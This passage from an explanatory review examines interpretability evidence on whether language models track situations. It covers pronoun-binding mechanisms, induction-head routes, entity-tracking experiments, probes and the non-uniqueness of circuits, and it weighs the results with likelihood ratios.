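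### A mixture that fits almost everything

Since no mechanism dominated, Trinley and colleagues combined all three in one formula. If binding predicts the pronoun $g$, recency $r$ and stereotype $s$, each possible answer $a$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a = g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a = r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a = s\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\ldots\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The weights $w$ are fitted separately for each language model. Suppose they are 0.4 for binding, 1.5 for recency when the latest pronoun is "she", and 1.0 for a stereotype of "he". Turning the three scores into probabilities, in the same way that attention weights are calculated, gives "they" 0.17, "she" 0.52 and "he" 0.31.

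The researchers compared such predictions with the probabilities the model actually gave after patching. They report that the mixture accounts for 91% to 99.5% of model behavior. These figures are similarities between probability distributions, which is different from the share of answers the formula predicts correctly. The measure is

$$\text{JSS} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}\right]$$

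where $P$ is the predicted distribution, $Q$ is the model's, and $M$ is the average of the two. It equals 1 when they are identical. If the formula gives "he" 0.5, "she" 0.4 and "they" 0.1, while the model gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the similarity is 0.992, although they disagree about the most probable pronoun.

Predicting the same probability for every pronoun is uninformative but can still score well. If a model gives one pronoun 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, predicting one third for each scores 0.83. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), which introduced the technique, reports this kind of baseline. With 20 options, equal probabilities scored about 0.50 and the full mixture 0.95, a clear improvement. Trinley and colleagues report no such baseline, but they do report scores for mixtures with mechanisms removed.

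| Model | All three | Without binding | Without recency | Without stereotype | Binding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.908 |
| OLMo-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.959 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.962 | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.936 | 0.864 |

Removing binding usually made little difference. Removing recency and stereotype together, which leaves only binding, lowered the score more than any other removal in eight of the ten models. The researchers conclude that recency and stereotype carry most of the signal, and that binding contributes little and sometimes adds noise.

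That seems true of the formula, but it's harder to accept of the models. When a second person is present, recency always gives the wrong pronoun. Stereotype gives the right one about a third of the time, because the passages use the three pronouns about equally often for every occupation. Yet Qwen-72B got 82% of these passages right, and Gemma-9B got 80%. Those models must be finding the right pronoun some other way, whether by binding or by a rule such as copying the first pronoun.

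The formula may understate the effect of binding because it gives binding a single weight for all three pronouns, while recency and stereotype get one weight per pronoun. The extra weights can capture a model's general bias toward one pronoun. Qwen-7B's "stereotype" is nearly always "he", so its stereotype term is little more than a fixed bonus for "he". That bonus helps predict Qwen-7B's answers but doesn't show that the occupation affects them.

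OLMo-13B's scores are also odd, because binding alone scores higher than all three mechanisms together, even though the full formula could match it by setting the other weights to zero. A problem with fitting the weights would explain this better than noise from binding.

Llama-8B seems to favor "they" when a passage mentions two people, a pattern that none of the three mechanisms describes well. With a second person present, it was right 97% of the time when the correct pronoun was "they", but only 33% of the time for "he" and 24% for "she". A recency rule would have been wrong every time.

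### Two routes for copying a pronoun

Some attention heads, called *induction heads*, continue patterns from earlier in a text. If "John Smith" has appeared once, an induction head makes "Smith" more likely the next time "John" appears. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words as concepts. The concept-copying heads also help translate words. With the token-copying heads switched off, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

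Trinley and colleagues propose that models choose pronouns by the same two routes. Binding and stereotype would use the concept route, since both depend on the occupation, and recency would use the token route. They looked for each route's heads by patching between passages that introduce the technician and the customer in opposite orders. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads and measured accuracy on 50 new passages per route.

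| Model | Route | Heads switched off | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Concept | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-7B | Concept | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-7B | Concept | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Llama-8B | Concept | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| OLMo-1B | Token | 72 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-8B | Token | 21 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-7B | Token | 1 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Switching off the chosen heads cut OLMo-1B's right answers from 47 to 8, fewer than the roughly 17 expected from guessing, so it mostly chose a wrong pronoun. Switching off 11 random heads lowered its accuracy by only 0.07. For Llama-8B, switching off the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 0.04, the same as switching off random ones.

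The token route was more spread out, at least in OLMo-1B, where it took removing 72 heads to produce a large drop, and removing 72 random heads already produced a drop of 0.22. In Qwen-7B, switching off a single head nearly doubled accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that the two routes compete. They think the head had been pushing the model towards the latest pronoun, and that removing it let the concept route determine the answer.

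The results show that a few heads matter a great deal in some models, but not that these heads perform the functions they are named for. In the example for the concept route, the technician takes "he" in both orders. A head that always retrieved the technician's pronoun would supply "he" both times, so exchanging its outputs would change little. The search therefore favors heads whose output depends on the order, such as one that copies the first pronoun.

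In the example for the token route, the text in which the researchers switch off heads describes the customer first and the technician second, so the latest pronoun is also the correct one. Removing a head that copies the latest pronoun should therefore lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. Unless the example is mislabeled, competition from such heads can't explain Qwen-7B's improvement.

### How models bind people to their properties

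Researchers have studied binding more thoroughly in texts without pronouns. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) told Llama-7B which object was in each of seven boxes, using statements such as "The apple is in box F", and asked what one of the boxes contained. The model was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and 72 of its attention heads were enough to reproduce that accuracy.

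To find out what these heads carried, the researchers patched in activations from a list with different boxes and objects. For many of the heads, this made the model name the object in the corresponding place on the original list. So these heads passed on a position, which later heads used to fetch the object. A model that worked this way could choose the technician's pronoun by looking up the pronoun of the first person mentioned.

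Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position isn't always enough. Suppose the text reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asks about Tim. The researchers patch in an activation from a second text, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The model's new answer indicates what the activation carried:

- "Jam" means it carried a position, since Joe is second in the original list.
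- "Ale" means it carried Ann's name, which the model then looked up in the original list.
- "Pie" means it carried a pointer to the answer itself.

All three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In a list of 20 pairs, position determined the answer for pairs near the beginning and end. It explained only about 20% of answers for pairs in the middle, where the models relied mainly on the other two mechanisms. RUFF passages with one extra sentence mention only two people, so position alone might be enough to determine the answer.

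Binding can also involve more than one property per person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models on texts that give each person several properties, such as a birthplace and a current home. They found a subspace arranged roughly like a grid, with one direction for the order in which people appear and another for the kind of property. Moving an activation along either direction changed the model's answer to the one expected for the neighboring person or property.

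The binding information in the same subspace barely depended on whether a text fitted gender stereotypes. In one set of passages, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, and the text later describes the person living in Canada as female. From the activation at "female", the researchers identified the right person 94% of the time in passages like this and 95% of the time when the genders fitted the stereotype. They acknowledge that their texts were synthetic and that the models may also use surface cues.

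A model may not use all the information it represents. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found in *Slot Machines* that Qwen3-32B represents the person being described and the previous person in separate directions at the same token. The model used both to answer who came after Alice in a list, but only the first to answer who was tall, although either would have been enough. Open models also did little better than guessing on sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which require two links at the word "food", one to Alice and one to Bob. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both newer than most of the models in these experiments, could handle such sentences.

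A stricter test of binding would help with pronouns too. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms* describes one for lists of two pairs.

The procedure in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) subtracts the average activation for questions about the first pair and adds the average for questions about the second. If the model answers by matching labels for the first and second pairs, it should switch to the other pair's answer, even for words not used to calculate the averages. For the technician and the customer, the same change should switch the model's answer from "they" to "she", regardless of the occupations and the stereotypes about them.

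### What binding leaves out

A link between "technician" and "they" is useful, but it is much less than a situation model. Trinley and colleagues point out that their binding mechanism relies on the two words occurring together in the first sentence, and that less straightforward texts could break it. In "The technician thanked the customer because he had waited patiently," the technician comes first and is the subject, so a rule based on order or grammatical role would attach "he" to the wrong person. To bind the pronoun correctly, a model first has to infer that customers wait for technicians more often than the reverse, or at least that people thank those who have waited for them.

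The first sentence of a RUFF passage mentions only one person, so it is clear who the pronoun refers to. Pronoun fidelity therefore tests whether a model can keep and reuse an obvious link between a person and a pronoun, rather than whether it can work out an unclear one, as it must with Paul and George.

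## What pronoun resolution can show about world models

A correct answer about the phone call shows how a system behaves. A world model, or a situation model built from it, would be something inside the system that produces that behavior. The less often a system without such a model would answer correctly, the more strongly the answer supports the model's existence.

### How much a right answer counts

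Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a *likelihood ratio*. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that a system models situations and $A$ the hypothesis that it relies on associations between words. The ratio compares how probable a pass is under each, and it multiplies whatever odds a person gave the two hypotheses beforehand:

$$\frac{P(S \mid \text{pass})}{P(A \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid S)}{P(\text{pass} \mid A)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(A)}$$

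The table compares an ordinary test with one in which researchers remove leaked and associative sentences and score the rest in pairs. The pass rates are invented.

| | Ordinary test | Cleaned test, scored in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of a system that models situations | 95% | 90% |
| Pass rate of an association-based system | 60% | 5% |
| A pass favors situation modeling by | 1.6 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
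| A failure favors association by | 8 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 |

Someone who started by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely would be 61% confident in situation modeling if the model passed the ordinary test, and 95% confident if it passed the cleaned one. Someone who started with 10% confidence in situation modeling would reach only 15% after the ordinary test and 67% after the cleaned one.

On the ordinary test, a failure is much more informative than a pass, provided that the sentences are well worded.

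Many weak results can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Ten passes at 1.6 to 1 each would then multiply to about 100 to 1. But a single habit, such as linking whoever "tried to" do something with "wasn't successful", can solve several sentences at once, and those passes should count as little more than one.

Levesque and his colleagues' case for Winograd schemas fits this framework well. A Turing test relies on human judges, and even a simple 1960s chatbot fooled people who knew it was a machine, according to the column in Quanta Magazine. A schema has a fixed answer, and the designers ruled out easy sentences to keep the association-based pass rate as low as possible, which is still the right aim for this kind of test.

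Nobody knows how often association-based systems pass the cleaned pairs, and the rate rises as systems learn subtler associations. If a newer one could pass 45% of them, a pass would favor situation modeling by only 2 to 1. The rock and vase experiments had a similar weakness, because how much word statistics seemed to explain depended on which language model the statistics came from.

### Biases that people and models share

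People also use surface cues. They tend to link a pronoun to the subject, and when a verb suggests that one person caused an event, they expect the explanation that follows to be about that person. Human readers can usually still say what happened in a text, so a preference for subjects doesn't show that a model fails to understand it.

Sharing the human preference for linking pronouns to subjects is not evidence that a model understands the text. Pronouns in ordinary text often refer to subjects, so a model can learn the pattern by predicting words. If 80% of systems that model situations and 80% of systems that rely on word associations would show a given human bias, observing that bias gives a likelihood ratio of one, so it doesn't help distinguish the two kinds.

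The two hypotheses make different predictions only when the cue and the situation favor different people, as when Paul is the one stuck in meetings and "he" isn't available.

Ordinary tests can contain too few of these conflicts to matter. Suppose a model follows the situation in a share $w$ of sentences and the cue in the rest, and that cue and situation agree in 90% of the test. The model gets all of those right, along with a share $w$ of the others:

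$$\text{accuracy} = 0.9 + 0.1w$$

With $w = 0.3$, it scores 93%, even though it follows the cue in most of the sentences where the choice matters. Reporting accuracy separately on the conflicting sentences would reveal this. People should be tested on the same sentences, because they also get some conflicts wrong, as the soup and stew questions showed.

### Four requirements for a situation model

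Even a high score on conflicts shows only that a system chose the right person. A system that represents the phone call itself should meet four requirements:

- **Entities persist.** Paul and George remain two distinct people throughout the text, whether it calls them by name, "he" or "his friend".
- **Properties update.** If George returns to his desk, he becomes available.
- **Answers depend on the properties.** Changing the stored fact that George is out changes the system's answer about "he".
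- **The representation serves other questions.** The system can use it to work out whether George has heard Paul's news yet.

Pronoun experiments test some of these properties more than others. Pronoun fidelity tests whether a link between a person and a pronoun persists, but nothing changes in its passages, so it doesn't test updating. The ALBERT circuit shows that the answer depends on information carried from the deciding word, but it doesn't show what that information describes. Researchers have tested updating and reuse mainly with objects, games and maps.

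### Objects that move

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, gave two transformers, BART and T5, texts that leave some changes unstated. One set contains instructions to drain, pour or mix beakers of colored liquid. The other follows a player through a text adventure, where taking the only key out of a chest leaves the chest empty. The researchers trained a linear probe to read each object's state from the vectors at the words that mention it.

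| | Beakers | Text adventure |
|---|---|---|
| Objects fully right, probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Objects fully right, assuming nothing has changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Whole situations right, probe on T5 | 14.3% | 53.8% |
| Whole situations right, assuming nothing has changed | 0.0% | 9.7% |

The vectors clearly contain information about changes, but for the beakers the probe does only moderately better than a guess that ignores every instruction. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that later work traced most of the probe's accuracy to trivial cases. A case is trivial if no instruction affects an object's container, because copying the opening description then gives the right answer (*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, 2024).

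*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) used a stricter test. The model reads a description of what several boxes contain, followed by a series of changes, and has to give the final contents. Models trained mainly on ordinary text failed at sizes up to 175 billion parameters, while GPT-3.5, which was also trained on a lot of code, had some success.

Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the boxes were too much like a programming exercise, so they wrote short stories about somebody tidying a room and asked 48 people and a range of models where an object had ended up. When the question was open-ended, human accuracy fell from 87% with one object in one place to 65% with three objects moved around. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, both with about 70 billion parameters, were almost always right at every level of difficulty. When the task was to prefer a correct continuation to an incorrect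 one, even a model with 410 million parameters matched people.

Replacing the objects with invented words such as "rint", or with unlikely ones such as "happiness", changed accuracy by at most three points. So the models weren't relying on where people usually keep keys and rings. But a model could answer all the printed examples of the open question just by naming the last place the text says the object was moved to. This shortcut would fail on a sentence like "She emptied the drawer into the box", where the key moves without being mentioned.

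The smaller models got worse as the stories became more complicated, much as people did, but the 70-billion-parameter models didn't. The models that struggled in the way people did were therefore worse at tracking the stories, which is another reason not to measure understanding by resemblance to people.

### Changes that the model gathers at the end

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working on the boxes task update a situation model after each sentence, as a reader might. A probe on CodeLlama-13B at the end of the question predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box the question was about. A probe for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model seems to collect the relevant facts once the question has identified the box.

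*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a similar process for stories about what characters believe. In this account, the model numbers characters, objects and states in order of appearance and links the numbers. When a question names a character and an object, the model then retrieves the right state.

Gathering facts late doesn't rule out a world model, since a person with the text in front of them could work this way and answer every question correctly. But Tang and colleagues found that when these models read "Remove the pill from Box 0", they mark the pill as gone without tying that mark to the box. This works only if each object appears once, as in the original test.

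They then wrote cases where it should fail. If there is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, removing the first shouldn't affect the second. But when asked about Box 3, CodeLlama-13B left out the pill there 56% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 27% of the time. Erasing the mark inside the model restored the pill to the answer in nearly three quarters of these failures, so the mark was a cause of the error. In another case, a peach is removed from one box and then put in a different one. CodeLlama left out the peach 62% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B only 1%.

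These results count as partial success on updating, because the models register changes but use a rule that fails when two things have the same name. The same method could test pronouns. Researchers could write a story about two men called George, only one of whom is out, add that a caller failed to reach him, and ask the model which George "him" refers to.

### Whether answers depend on the stored facts

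Li and colleagues tested the causal requirement directly. They wrote two texts about the same beakers, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. They took T5's vectors for the second beaker from the second text and inserted them into its encoding of the first text. If T5 uses these vectors as a record of the beakers, it should treat both beakers as empty and suggest no instruction that uses the contents of either.

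The intervention created a situation that neither text described, and about 75% of T5's suggestions fitted it, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unaltered texts. By contrast, most pronoun experiments with patching can only swap one known answer for another. However, the texts in this experiment were synthetic, and the researchers had trained T5 further on text of the same kind.

Experiments with chess, by contrast, give reason for caution. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small transformers on lists of moves, then tested them against a program that chose legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the legal moves the model rated most probable, and in 97% of games against this program. The researchers also trained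 probes that could read the board from the models' activations, but in most models the recovered board had no causal role in choosing the next move.

A probe that finds "George is unavailable" in a model's activations would leave the same doubt.

### Using one representation for several questions

Two descriptions of the same situation should support the same conclusions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with a method they call sequence compression. They trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and a probe could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model trained on shortest routes allowed the same continuations only about 10% of the time.

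Forcing a random detour at 1% of turns also reduced that model's share of valid trips from 99% to 69%. A model trained on random wandering still completed 97% of its trips when half the turns were detours, although it passed the compression test only half the time. So a model can fail a strict test of coherence and still be robust enough for a related task.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about what could still be true. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers didn't test people.

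"Mitt narrowly defeated Rick" and "Rick was narrowly defeated by Mitt" describe the same election, but people interpret a following "him" differently after each, so they would fail a compression test that compared their pronoun choices. The test's questions should be about facts that don't change with the wording, such as who lost.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment that tested whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new problem. The researchers trained a transformer on the paths of planets until its predictions were almost perfect, then briefly trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows from the same physics. The formulas that best fitted its answers differed between samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law.

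Models trained on the board game Othello suggest why. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong but drew a board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept enough information about the board to predict which moves could come next. A language model might likewise keep only enough information about the phone call to choose between Paul and George. Porada found similar brittleness in language tasks, where models with strong benchmark scores often failed when the context changed slightly.

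Each of these small transformers learned from a single kind of sequence. Text is more varied, and a story about Paul may go on to mention almost any consequence of the call. Predicting the story well could therefore require a fuller record of what happened, but whether it does has to be tested in particular models.

### More than one circuit for the same behavior

If behavior doesn't settle the question, we can look inside the model, but a circuit that explains a behavior may not be the only one that does. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) returned to the repeated-names task in GPT-2. They searched for a small set of connections that still picks the right name when all the others are switched off. After finding one set, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections.

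The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Each got every sentence right, but they shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set. Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are meaningful, but that researchers shouldn't call any of them *the* mechanism for the task.

Part of this variety arises because the search requires only that the right name score higher than the wrong one. With so many connections to choose from, it might find a set that works but that the full model never uses as a unit. Chen and colleagues tried another search method with two different targets. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits had to preserve only the choice of name, and by 34% when they had to preserve the model's probabilities for all words, so the stricter target reduced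 the variety but didn't eliminate it.

Other evidence suggests the problem isn't confined to GPT-2. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama-2 7B in which several circuits write the answer at the same time. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and rarer when it is high. Winograd sentences may therefore be particularly prone to this problem, since the models researchers have traced on them often had low confidence.

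Several mechanisms can produce the same answer, which weakens negative conclusions about world models as much as positive ones. A model with a head that copies the latest pronoun may also have a second mechanism that keeps track of people. The mixture of binding, recency and stereotype proposed for pronoun fidelity assumes that several mechanisms operate together. ALBERT's indirect route through the names could exist alongside a plain association that would have given the same answer.

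If pronoun accuracy falls when a component is switched off, that doesn't show the component is specific to pronouns. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, overlap heavily between tasks, and that removing one task's circuit damages other tasks as much as that task. An experimenter who disables a "pronoun" head should therefore check that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

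The detailed pronoun circuits also come from models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. In the boxes task, Llama 3.1 70B almost never lost track of the peach, while CodeLlama-13B usually did, so a mechanism that explains a small model's failures may not apply to a larger one.

### What predicting text can teach

The column in Quanta Magazine argues that a machine exposed only to language can't learn to understand it. To follow a sentence about a sports car passing a mail truck, a reader has to know that vehicles are objects moving through space, driven by people with their own purposes. Writers seldom spell this out. On this view, machines would first need something like the basic grasp of space and time that some cognitive scientists think infants are born with.

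Li and colleagues argue for the opposite possibility. If someone takes the only item out of a chest, a coherent story can't continue with them taking an apple from it. Learning which sentences can follow therefore pushes a system to keep track of what is in the chest, even if no sentence says that it is empty. Their probes worked much better on models pretrained on general text than on untrained ones, which suggests that text prediction had taught the models something about changing situations.

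The evidence goes against the strongest version of the claim that text isn't enough, because models trained on text can carry information about changes the text doesn't state and, at least for the beakers, use it. The evidence doesn't settle whether the models have the concepts the column describes, since a model that records that a beaker is empty could produce sensible instructions without any notion of what liquid is.

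Understanding and shortcuts could also be treated as the ends of a scale. In the stories about tidying, the Pythia models improved steadily from 54% accuracy at 70 million parameters to 90% at 12 billion, with no obvious point at which tracking began. People fell along the scale too, since their accuracy depended on how much they had to follow in the story. The share $w$ of conflicts that a system resolves by the situation is one way to express its place on that scale.

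However, a single number wouldn't show that a system can meet one of the four requirements well and another badly. Llama 3.1 70B nearly always kept track of an object that left one box and entered another, but it still confused two pills more than a quarter of the time. A rise in $w$ could also come from either a fuller representation of situations or a more elaborate set of associations that happens to cover the conflicts in the test. To distinguish between these, researchers would need to test new conflicts that the associations don't cover and intervene on the facts the system is supposed to have stored.
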